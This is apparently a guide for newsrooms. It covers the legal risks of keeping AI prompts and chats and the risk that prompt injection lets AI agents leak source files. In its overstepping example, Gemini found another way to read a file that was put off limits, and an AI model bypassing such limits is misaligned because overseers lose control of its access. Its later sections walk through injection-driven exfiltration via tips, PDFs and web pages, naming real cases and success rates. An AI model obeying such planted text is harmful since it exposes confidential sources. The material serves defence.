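Bodney warns that prompts could also show hostility, which is different from actual malice. Some state laws also recognise common-law malice, which Arizona defines as hatred, contempt or ill will. If the reporter typed, "Find the most damaging reading of this file, even if it's a stretch," the hospital's lawyers could use the prompt to argue that she had decided what to write before checking the facts. If she had asked for innocent explanations of the staffing figures, that prompt would help her.

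A prompt written during the reporting can be more persuasive than what the reporter says in court two years later. Bodney has seen the same problem with email. In libel cases he has had to review two years of messages from ten journalists, and what they wrote privately can do more damage to a defence than the disputed sentences in the story. He thinks journalists become too comfortable at the keyboard and forget that others may read what they type. A chatbot's conversational replies could make this worse.

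A libel defendant is in an especially difficult position when the story depends on a confidential source. Naming the source might help the reporter show that she had good reason to believe the story, but it would break her promise. Refusing can also hurt her defence. In *Downing v. Monitor Publishing* (1980), New Hampshire's highest court said that if a libel defendant refused an order to name a source, the court should presume that the source didn't exist. A newsroom can reduce this risk by finding documents or named witnesses that independently support the story.

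### When a newsroom can delete prompts

Bodney advises newsrooms to decide how long to keep prompts and why, and to follow that policy consistently. He considers it "terribly risky" for a reporter to respond to threatening messages from the subject of a story by destroying prompts just before publication. An opposing lawyer could then suggest in court that the reporter deleted them out of embarrassment.

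Bodney has suggested that newsrooms keep notes until the deadline for bringing a lawsuit passes. A newsroom might keep its notes for one year if people have one year to sue for libel, or for two if they have two years to sue for false light, a claim that a publication portrayed someone misleadingly. Broadcasters can explain that they routinely reuse tape because storage costs money, but he struggles to think of a similar reason for deleting prompts.

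Protecting sources is a plausible reason for deleting prompts quickly. Keeping prompts for a year may help a newsroom defend a libel case, but it also gives leak investigators and hackers a year to obtain them. A newsroom could set a short deletion period for prompts containing source material and keep its other prompts for longer. It would need to write down its reasons before any dispute arose and apply the rule to every story, including those where the prompts would have helped its defence.

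The newsroom has to stop deleting prompts on schedule when it expects a lawsuit. Suppose it normally deletes prompts after 30 days, and on day 20 the hospital's lawyers send a letter threatening to sue. The newsroom's lawyers would probably have to preserve the relevant prompts, even if those prompts name the employee. They should also check that the software has actually stopped deleting them. The Times lost five months of logs even though its lawyers had ordered a hold.

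## Can material be taken from the AI company itself, without the journalist knowing?

In the United States, investigators can get a reporter's chats, recordings and account details from the company that stores them, and a court can forbid the company to tell her. Investigators who wanted the hospital reporter's notebook would have to search her home or subpoena her, and either way she could call a lawyer. They can get her ChatGPT history from OpenAI without going through her. The law also protects the notebook more clearly, because lawmakers designed most protections for journalists around material that journalists hold themselves.

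### The third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment generally requires investigators to get a warrant before searching someone's private papers. Under the third-party doctrine, people usually lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Taken literally, the doctrine would cover everything a reporter types into a chatbot.

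Courts have since narrowed it. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states held that investigators need a warrant to read emails stored with an internet provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of a phone's location records, even though the phone company had collected them.

A chat with an interview pasted into it is more like an email than a list of dialled numbers, so investigators probably need a warrant for it. The vendor's terms could weaken that argument, as they weakened Heppner's claim of privilege. The *Warshak* court thought a provider might remove its customers' expectation of privacy by announcing that it would inspect and monitor their emails, so a newsroom contract that forbids human review would also help preserve the warrant argument.

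### What each kind of demand can reach

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, sets rules for companies that carry or store other people's electronic communications. It protects the contents of a communication more strongly than account records.

| Demand | Who approves it | What it can reach | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | No judge | Nothing yet; the company must save a copy for 90 days, renewable once | A copy of her chats as they stood that day |
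| Subpoena | A prosecutor or grand jury, usually without a judge | Name, address, payment details, login times and internet addresses | That she has an account, and when she used it |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | A judge, on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other records about the account, but not contents | Possibly when she uploaded a recording, and how long it was |
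| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Contents | The interview, the 40-page file, her questions and the answers |

The Act also lets investigators obtain some stored contents without a warrant if they notify the user, but large providers have generally insisted on a warrant since *Warshak*. OpenAI (2026) says in its *Government User Data Request Policy* that its US company discloses contents to law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent.

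Records alone can still expose the hospital employee, because a transcription vendor's file records might show when the recording began. A recording's title is harder to classify as either a record or content. Prosecutors generally treat an email's subject line as content, so a title such as "Mustafa Aksu" should probably need a warrant too.

The Act often protects journalists better against private opponents than against the government. A company it covers may disclose the contents of communications only in listed situations, and a civil subpoena isn't one of them. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple subpoenaed a news website's email host to find out who had leaked details of an unreleased product to the site. A California appeals court blocked the subpoena under the Act. If the same protection applies to chatbots, a hospital suing for libel would have to demand the chats from the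 reporter, who can claim reporter's privilege.

OpenAI has a separate procedure for these cases. In a notice published in April, OpenAI (2026) says it accepts civil subpoenas issued by, or registered through, a California court. It promises to notify users before disclosing their data where this is legally possible and appropriate. It may also object if a litigant hasn't first tried to get an opponent's data from the opponent.

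### Does the Act cover a chatbot?

The Act covers services that let people send or receive electronic communications, such as email, and services that offer the public computer storage or processing. A chatbot stores and processes its users' text, so it seems to fit the second description.

But the ban on disclosing contents applies to a storage or processing service only if the company holds the material solely to provide that service and has no permission to access it for anything else. An opposing lawyer could argue that a vendor that trains its models on users' chats fails this test. In 2024 a California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta, which use their customers' content for their own business purposes, though the state's Supreme Court then agreed to review the case. Otter, which trains on recordings, would be more exposed to this argument than Trint, which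 says it doesn't.

If the Act doesn't apply, a litigant could ask the vendor for the contents of the chats. Whether a criminal case required a warrant would then depend on the Fourth Amendment and the company's policy. The reporter might also benefit, because the Act's gag provision applies only to companies the Act covers. OpenAI and Anthropic both cite the Act's section on preservation requests when they describe their procedures, which suggests that they consider themselves covered.

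### The order for journalists' LinkedIn records

A federal appeals court decided a case on 10 November 2026 that shows how such a demand works, although it concerned LinkedIn rather than an AI company. The government was investigating a leak of classified information about a secret US military operation abroad. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) identifies the government's application as one for a section 2703(d) order, which requires less than probable cause.

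Prosecutors wanted a log covering 18 months that showed whom a group of journalists had messaged on LinkedIn, but not the contents of the messages. A district judge approved the order and barred LinkedIn from telling the journalists, according to Yemi, in *Reagan judge delivers stinging rebuke over Trump DOJ’s secret records grab*. LinkedIn appealed.

The journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories in those 18 months, according to the Free Speech Center's *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* (2026). The log would have exposed every confidential source they had contacted on the site, most of whom had nothing to do with the leak. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, unanimously found the order "substantially overbroad". Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson wrote that district courts shouldn't approve requests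 just because the records are "logistically feasible to compile".

*Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation* (2026), from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that the committee's president, Bruce Brown, predicted the opinion would quickly become a leading one. The opinion gives journalists a useful argument about AI accounts. A chatbot history, like a message log, covers many stories, so a demand for the whole history would include sources the investigators have no reason to identify.

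The victory was only partial, because the court refused to cancel the order and instead told the district judge to narrow it. Prosecutors may still get the records that lead to the source they are looking for. The result also depended on LinkedIn, because if it had complied with the original order, the government would have had the log before any of the journalists could object. A small transcription company may be less willing to pay for an appeal.

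The Howard Center's interview with David Bodney raises the possibility that someone could subpoena an AI company for a reporter's prompts, but it doesn't describe an actual case. The AI companies' reports can't show whether this has happened, because they don't list journalists separately among the affected users.

### Gag orders and promises of notice

Under the Stored Communications Act, a judge can order a company not to tell a user about a demand if there is reason to believe that telling the user would endanger someone's safety or lead to flight from prosecution, destruction of evidence, intimidation of witnesses, or serious harm to the investigation. In a leak case, prosecutors could argue that a reporter who learned of the demand would warn her source, who might then delete messages or leave the country.

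Judges have to consider these risks themselves. In a case brought by the social network X, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck down a gag order that covered subpoenas the government hadn't yet issued. Garland's *Federal Court Invalidates Prospective Blanket NDO* quotes the court's finding that a judge could hardly predict whose accounts the government would later investigate. Paul, Weiss' *DC Circuit Limits Scope of Non-Disclosure Orders* notes that the court still left room for an order covering a category of subpoenas, if the judge's findings were equally broad.

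This helps only if someone contests the order, and the reporter can't contest one she doesn't know about. Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* argues that the best time to challenge secrecy is when a judge issues the order, because courts tend to keep grand jury investigation records sealed afterwards.

OpenAI says it notifies users before it discloses their data to a government, unless the law prohibits this. It may also not notify them in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency or when someone has taken over the account. If a gag order prevented notice, OpenAI notifies the user when the order expires. Anthropic's policy is similar. These promises help, but they protect journalists least in a leak investigation, where prosecutors have the most reason to ask for a gag order.

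The delay can be long. In 2023, federal agents secretly searched months of emails, messages and files in the Google and Twitter accounts of Tim Burke, a Florida journalist who had published unaired footage from a Fox News interview. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ’s secret search of journalist’s accounts omitted press law* reports that a lawsuit he filed in September 2026 revealed the searches. Burke was himself under investigation and now faces criminal charges, so his case differs from that of a reporter whom investigators regard only as a witness.

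Deleting a chat may not help if investigators send a preservation request before the company erases its copy. Suppose the hospital reporter deletes a chat on 1 March and OpenAI would normally erase it by 31 March. If investigators send a request on 20 March and OpenAI still has a copy, it could keep that copy until 18 June, or until 16 September with an extension, while investigators apply for a warrant. OpenAI says it may notify users of a preservation request "when circumstances warrant", a weaker promise than the one it makes about disclosure.

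### How often governments ask AI companies for data

The table gives the number of requests, with the number that led to disclosure in brackets where the company has published it. It leaves out national security demands.

| Company and period | Account records | Contents | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
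| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

The newest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Compared with OpenAI's report for the second half of 2024, requests for records and for contents have both risen about elevenfold in 18 months. The requests are still rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and the rise may partly reflect ChatGPT's growing number of users.

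One request can cover several people. The two requests for contents that Anthropic received covered eight accounts, and its seven preservation requests covered 29. The report for the second half of 2025 was still the latest on Anthropic's transparency hub when the company last updated the hub on 23 July (Anthropic, 2026).

The US government can also demand data under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or identify a user through a national security letter. Companies are allowed to report the number of these demands only as a range. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic between 0 and 99 for 2024. A leak investigator's demand could be among them, but because both ranges start at zero, they don't show whether either company received any demands.

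Google's reports cover far more requests but give less detail about AI. According to Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs*, they include every category of government request from every country and list US national security demands separately. *Google User Data Requests*, a compilation of Google's data up to 2025, breaks requests down by country and type of legal demand. Neither source shows how many requests were for Gemini chats.

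In October 2025, Forbes reported on the first publicly known US warrant for ChatGPT data. Homeland Security agents were investigating the administrator of a child abuse website, who had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some harmless prompts. The agents asked OpenAI for information about the person who had typed those prompts. This probably wasn't the first such demand, since OpenAI had already disclosed user content in ten cases in the second half of 2024.

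The method is worrying for journalists because the agents started with text a user had entered and asked which account it came from. An investigator who suspected that a reporter had pasted a leaked document into ChatGPT might ask OpenAI who had entered a distinctive sentence from it. OpenAI's current policy requires agencies to identify the account "unambiguously", which gives the company grounds to resist such a request.

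### The Justice Department's rules for journalists' records

The Justice Department has its own regulation on obtaining journalists' records, 28 CFR 50.10. Under President Biden, it broadly prohibited prosecutors from using subpoenas, court orders or warrants against journalists in leak investigations. Attorney General Pam Bondi replaced that version with one that took effect on 1 May 2025 and allows search warrants in investigations of leaks of both classified and unclassified information.

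The 2025 rule keeps some limits on subpoenas and warrants aimed at the press, which it calls "extraordinary measures". For a search warrant, prosecutors need approval up to the attorney general. They must draft the warrant narrowly and should use methods such as keyword searches to avoid unrelated reporting. In the memo announcing the change, Bondi also said that journalists are presumptively entitled to advance notice, but the LinkedIn gag order shows that such a presumption may offer little protection in practice.

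Because this is the department's own policy, the attorney general can change it, and journalists generally can't sue to enforce it. Public pressure and lawyers can matter more than the policy. In June 2026 the department withdrew grand jury subpoenas to reporters at The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, although its reasons weren't clear (Richer and Tucker, 2026, *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say*). A month later it withdrew its subpoenas to New York Times reporters after admitting legal errors (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026, *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*). A secret order to a vendor wouldn't attract the same opposition, because in each of these cases the journalists or their employers knew about the demand.

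### The Privacy Protection Act and the Natanson search

The Justice Department can't change the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, because it is a statute. Congress passed it after the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper's offices in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978). The act generally bars officials investigating a crime from searching for or seizing material held by someone who intends to publish it, which leads them to use a subpoena instead.

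The Act gives the strongest protection to work product, such as notes and drafts. Officials can seize it only if they have probable cause to believe that the person holding it committed the crime in question, or if someone could die or suffer serious injury. They can seize other documents on the same grounds, or use a warrant to prevent their destruction. The Act doesn't protect contraband or the fruits of a crime.

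The search of Hannah Natanson's home in January 2026 tested this law. Investigators wanted evidence against Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor they accused of giving her classified information. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026), which Magistrate Judge William Porter wrote in February, describes how the warrant was approved. He rejected the first application because he was concerned the government was trying to collect information about her other sources. He also rejected a second. After five hours of discussion and several more drafts, he signed a warrant limited to records from or about Perez-Lugones since 1 October 2025.

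At 6:05 the next morning, the FBI took Natanson's devices, including a portable drive and an exercise watch. The devices held far more than the warrant covered. In under a year, she had developed almost 1,200 confidential sources at more than 120 federal agencies. Most had contacted her through Signal, but she read their messages on the phone and computer that the FBI seized. The devices probably also held information about her colleagues' sources, recordings, drafts, and messages with lawyers and her doctor.

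If a reporter stays logged in to a chatbot, whoever seizes her laptop may also be able to read her chats, even if the newsroom has a careful contract with the vendor.

The Post's lawyers contacted the government the same day, and a week later they asked Porter to intervene. He immediately barred investigators from examining the devices. The government wanted a filter team, a separate group of its own staff, to sort the files before prosecutors saw them. Porter refused, comparing the plan to putting a fox in charge of the Post's henhouse, and said the court would search for the relevant records itself.

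Porter also criticised the government's lawyers for not mentioning the Privacy Protection Act in their warrant application, one of 46 applications the government made to the court that week. He admitted that he hadn't known about the Act himself, and said that if he had, he might well have rejected the application and told prosecutors to use a subpoena.

On 4 May, District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld Porter's plan in a second *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. He noted that as few as a handful of documents might be relevant to the case, compared with more than a thousand that weren't. The government argued that the Act didn't apply because it was looking for contraband or the fruits of a crime. Trenga held that finding some unprotected files on a device doesn't entitle investigators to search the protected ones.

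These rulings protected most of Natanson's sources because she knew about the search and her lawyers could tell the judge about the Act. With a secret warrant to a vendor, the judge hears only from the government. In Burke's case, prosecutors also failed to mention the Act to the judges who approved searches of his online accounts.

The Act also may not protect a reporter's files at an AI company. It covers material possessed by someone who intends to publish it, and OpenAI does not plan to publish the hospital interview. The reporter could argue that she still possesses her chats because she can open and delete them. That is a sensible reading, since a journalist's notes serve the same purpose wherever she keeps them, but prosecutors could contest it.

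### What the PRESS Act would change

The PRESS Act, a proposed federal shield law, would fill much of this gap. It would generally bar the federal government from forcing journalists to reveal their sources, and from forcing service providers to hand over information about journalists' accounts. It defines a provider as anyone who stores, processes or transmits information electronically to provide a service to customers. This definition is broad enough to include chatbots and transcription services, even if the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover them.

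The bill would also usually require the government to notify the journalist and give them a chance to object before a court ordered a provider to disclose anything. A judge could delay the notice in some circumstances, and the bill makes exceptions for terrorism and imminent violence.

The House of Representatives passed the bill without opposition in January 2024. In November, Donald Trump urged Republicans to kill it, and in December Senator Tom Cotton blocked an attempt to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so supporters have to start again in both chambers.

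### Are AI vendors covered in Europe?

Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act could protect material held by an AI company. Besides media organisations and their editorial staff, it covers people who might have information about a source because of their "regular or professional relationship" with either. EU states can't oblige them to disclose that information, or search them to find it, unless an exception applies. The main source protections took effect in August 2025.

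A transcription company under contract to a newspaper arguably fits these words, because it has the recording as a result of its professional relationship with the paper. The case is weaker for a chatbot that a freelancer uses through a free personal account. OpenAI, for example, treats her like any other customer and may not know that she is a journalist. A court could also decide that the phrase was meant for people such as lawyers and technicians who work closely with reporters. A newsroom could strengthen its case by stating in the contract that the vendor will hold confidential journalistic material.

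Even if the Act covers the vendor, a state can set the protection aside if its law allows this, an overriding public interest justifies it in the particular case, and the measure is proportionate. A court or another independent authority must normally approve the measure beforehand, which would at least stop a police force from demanding a reporter's chats on its own authority.

### British law looks at who holds the material

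The UK isn't bound by the European Media Freedom Act. Section 10 of the Contempt of Court Act 1981 stops a court from requiring someone to reveal the source of information in a publication "for which he is responsible", unless disclosure is necessary for justice, national security or the prevention of disorder or crime. A newspaper is responsible for its article, but a company that transcribed an interview for it probably isn't, and so probably can't rely on section 10.

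The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 makes it difficult for police in England and Wales to obtain confidential journalistic material. But under the Act, material is journalistic only if the person who possesses it acquired or created it for journalism. A newsroom could argue that a transcription company received its recording for that purpose. That argument would be harder to make about an AI company that processes millions of customers' files in the same way.

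Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an authority that wants communications data, such as call records, to identify a journalist's source generally needs approval from a judicial commissioner, who is an independent judge. The journalist normally isn't told about the request, so she has no chance to argue against it.

### Storing data abroad

OpenAI serves ChatGPT users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, which requires a judicially authorised order from Irish authorities before disclosing user data. Agencies outside Ireland usually have to go through Irish legal channels, although OpenAI allows direct disclosure in some cases. Journalists in the UK, like users in most other places, deal with OpenAI's American company instead.

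Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a company subject to US jurisdiction must respond to a valid demand by handing over data it possesses or controls, even if the data is stored in another country. If Michael Lista, the Canadian reporter, had sent his interviews with asylum-seekers to an American vendor, American investigators could still have obtained them with a valid demand even if the vendor stored them in Canada. The European Media Freedom Act doesn't bind American prosecutors, who might likewise obtain data held by OpenAI's Irish company if its US parent controls that data.

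The CLOUD Act also allows agreements that let foreign authorities go directly to American companies for data. Under one with the UK, in force since October 2022, British authorities investigating serious crime can send orders to US providers instead of asking the American government to obtain the data, provided the orders don't target people in the United States.

Choosing a vendor outside the United States helps only if the companies that handle its data are also beyond the reach of US legal demands. Trint is based in London, but it stores customers' files with Amazon, an American company. If Trint alone controls the encryption keys, Amazon might be able to hand over only encrypted files, so a newsroom should ask Trint who holds the keys.

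## Can a tip, document or web page make an AI agent leak a newsroom's files?

A tip, document or web page can make an AI agent leak a newsroom's files if the agent can search those files and has some way to send data out. Someone writes a message containing instructions for an AI, and the agent reads it during its normal work and follows them. This requires no court order or stolen password. Researchers have shown it in products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and Anthropic. The newest models resist most attempts, but anyone can send a newsroom's tip inbox as many messages as they like.

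### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

If an email says "delete everything", an ordinary mail program only displays the words, because it keeps its own instructions apart from the text it handles. A language model has no such barrier, because it receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's request more weight than the email. But the model has only learned to do this from examples, and it sometimes fails.

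Prompt injection is text in a document, email or web page that an AI system treats as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands and the visitor's text to the database separately, but language models have no reliable equivalent. Willison adds in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models don't behave the same way every time, so an instruction that fails once may work later.

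Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fooling a chatbot into breaking its rules is easier than you think* describes research in which some open source models mistook a user's words for their own reasoning. The researchers used this to get forbidden answers, not to steal files, but the weakness is similar to the one behind prompt injection. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

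### The three conditions for a theft

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content (anything an attacker could have written), and can communicate with the outside world. The last condition is easy to overlook because an agent can leak information without sending an email. When it opens a web page or loads an image, the request goes to whoever runs that site and can carry information with it.

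Suppose a newsroom connects one agent to its tip inbox, its shared drive and the web, so that the agent can check each tip against earlier reporting. This setup meets all three conditions, because the drive holds source material, strangers write the tips, and the agent can send data out through the web. The other tips in the inbox are also private data.

In the hospital case, the data could flow like this:

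1. The reporter emails her draft and the 40-page file to her editor and saves the interview transcript on the shared drive. The agent can search the mailbox and the drive.
2. Someone who wants to identify the hospital's leaker writes to the tip address. The message includes text meant for an AI.
3. The agent opens the message to sort it, so the text enters the model's input alongside the newsroom's instructions.
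4. The model treats the text as a request and searches for material about the hospital. The transcript enters the input too.
5. The agent makes a web request that carries details from the transcript to the sender.

The newsroom may see only a correctly sorted tip. The sender doesn't need the whole transcript, because the remark about working nights and the description of the meeting would be enough for someone with the hospital's access log to narrow 45 names to four.

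According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Phishing prevention and email hygiene*, virtually every "sophisticated" hack of a reporter or newsroom involves a fairly simple email attack. Phishing works only if a person clicks or types something, but an email containing a prompt injection may work as soon as an AI agent reads it.

### Cases in products that people use

Aim Labs, a security research group, found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it in January 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The attack required only one email. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that it got past several protections one after another, including Microsoft's software for detecting injected prompts.

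Radware, a security company, found a similar flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches many sources and writes a report. Radware told OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* reports that the attack worked only if the user had connected Gmail and asked for research that used the web. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on an organisation's own computers or network couldn't have detected the leak, according to Radware's *ShadowLeak*.

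The Salesforce and Claude cases in the table come from Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

| Product | Finder and publication date | Where the text came from | Data within reach | What the user had to do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Aim Labs, June 2025 | An email | Material Copilot could draw on from connected Microsoft 365 services | No click | Microsoft patched its service in May 2025 |
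| ChatGPT Deep Research (ShadowLeak) | Radware, September 2025 | An email | The Gmail inbox | Connect Gmail and ask for web research | OpenAI patched its service in August 2025 |
| Salesforce Agentforce (ForcedLeak) | Sasi Levi and Noma Security, September 2025 | A public web form | Sales contacts' details | Ask the AI about the form entry | Salesforce corrected its list of approved sites and stopped the agent from creating links to untrusted ones |
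| Claude's web-reading tool | Ayush Paul, July 2026 | A web page | Details Claude remembered from earlier chats | Have Claude read the page | Anthropic stopped the tool from following links inside pages it had fetched |

The Salesforce case is the closest to a newsroom's tip form. A stranger filled in a form meant for potential customers, and the text had no effect until an employee asked the AI about that entry. In the Claude case, Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer. The same three facts about a source would usually identify them, even though they are much less than a whole inbox.

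Documents leaked to a newsroom are a risk too. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram showed that a PDF containing text invisible to a human reader could make an agent in Notion, a note-taking and document app, leak a list of clients when the user did nothing more than ask for a summary. Reporters regularly receive PDFs from people they don't know, and would naturally ask an agent to summarize them.

Newer agents have had similar flaws. In May 2026 Willison described one in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user without asking for approval. If an attacker had influenced the message, opening it could leak download links to the user's files. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July. *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (SC Media, 2026) reports that a month later, a researcher's attack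 could still make Grok leak users' chats, although its developer had known about the attack since June.

These were all demonstrations by researchers. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak against real victims, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. But an attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, did cause harm. AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta* describes how text that an outsider submitted to the project manipulated an AI agent that sorted incoming reports, a job much like sorting tips. The attack led to the theft of publishing credentials and the release of a malicious version of the software.

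*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes criminals building tools for such attacks.

None of these cases targeted journalists. That is only mildly reassuring, because a newsroom that lost data the way Radware described would have been unlikely to notice.

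### How often attacks succeed

The most useful recent comparison is in the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It reports results from a test with 28 scenarios in which attackers try to make an agent do things such as leak private data or delete files. The security company Gray Swan developed the test with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. The 1,130 attacks came from a competition, and the organisers chose ones that tended to work on more than one model.

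| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15 attempts if each were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The last column is calculated from the first, as explained below. The other versions of GPT-5.6 were easier to attack. The figure within 15 attempts was 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A newsroom that picks a less capable model to get better retention terms should therefore be careful about using it as an agent. It may be fine for summarising a file the reporter trusts but a poor choice for reading strangers' email.

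Anthropic ran this comparison and its own models did best, but other results are broadly consistent with it. In an earlier public contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Gray Swan counted 8,648 successes, or about 3.2%, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, as a tip would, than when they came directly through the chat.

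Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)*, a small test specific to email, lists attack success rates from May 2026 ranging from 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 12%. With only 50 cases, the 2% represents one successful attack.

Extra safeguards around a model can greatly reduce the share of attacks that succeed. When Claude Opus 4.8 controlled a web browser, 31.5% of attempts to hijack it succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. For Opus 5, the rate without safeguards was 3.7%. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, called auto mode, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Auto mode uses one program to look for injected instructions in what the agent reads and another to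 block dangerous actions.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent, and none of the 720 attempts got past auto mode. Willison would love to believe that this solves the problem for coding agents, but he wants more independent confirmation. A true success rate of 0.1% could easily produce no successes in 720 attempts, and the test can't rule out a rate of up to about 0.4%.

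Newer models seem to resist prompt injection at least as well as earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes that resistance improved in those models too.

### Why a low rate still matters to a tip inbox

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent (one failure doesn't change the odds of the next), the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Opus 5, p is 0.2%, or 0.002:

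- 15 attempts: 1 − 0.998¹⁵ = 3%
- 100 attempts: 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 18%
- 500 attempts: 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ = 63%

At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 96% chance.

Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are too high. The table above shows the gap at 15 attempts, and it can be much wider. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78% after eight attempts, but it took 200 to reach 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance of at least one success after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

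Attempts aren't independent, partly because some setups are weak and others hold up however often someone tries. In Anthropic's own test of Opus 5 operating a computer, attackers made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of the successes were in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. A newsroom generally can't tell whether its own setup is a weak one.

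Anthropic says its tests are harsher than real life because most attackers don't know how their target has configured the agent, and because repeated attempts make detection more likely. But repeated attempts would be less likely to stand out in a tip inbox, which gets strange messages every day from people who write repeatedly. An attacker could also practise on their own copy of the same product and send the newsroom only the version that worked.

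Willison argues that blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because a determined attacker will find the remaining 1%. That seems right for a newsroom with a source who could go to prison, though 99% is probably fine for a mailbox of press releases.

### Defences and their costs

The most dependable defences remove one of the three conditions. Meta's security researchers have made this a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an unsupervised agent should have at most two of them. Running the model on the newsroom's own computers doesn't by itself remove any of the conditions, because a local model can also follow instructions in a tip.

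The newsroom can give the agent that reads tips an account with no access to source files. A hijacked agent then can't find the hospital interview, but it also can't check a new tip against it, so a reporter has to do that. The account's permissions should enforce this separation, because the agent may not follow a written instruction to stay out of a folder. In a 2025 demonstration against Google's Antigravity coding tool, Gemini found another way to read a file that the tool's settings had put off limits. To protect the other tips in the inbox as well, the newsroom would need to have the agent handle each message separately, with no search and no memory of earlier messages.

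An agent with read-only access to a mailbox can't forward an email or delete evidence. Reporters have to send their own replies, which is a minor inconvenience. But the agent can still leak emails if it can also open web pages, which is how the ShadowLeak attack worked.

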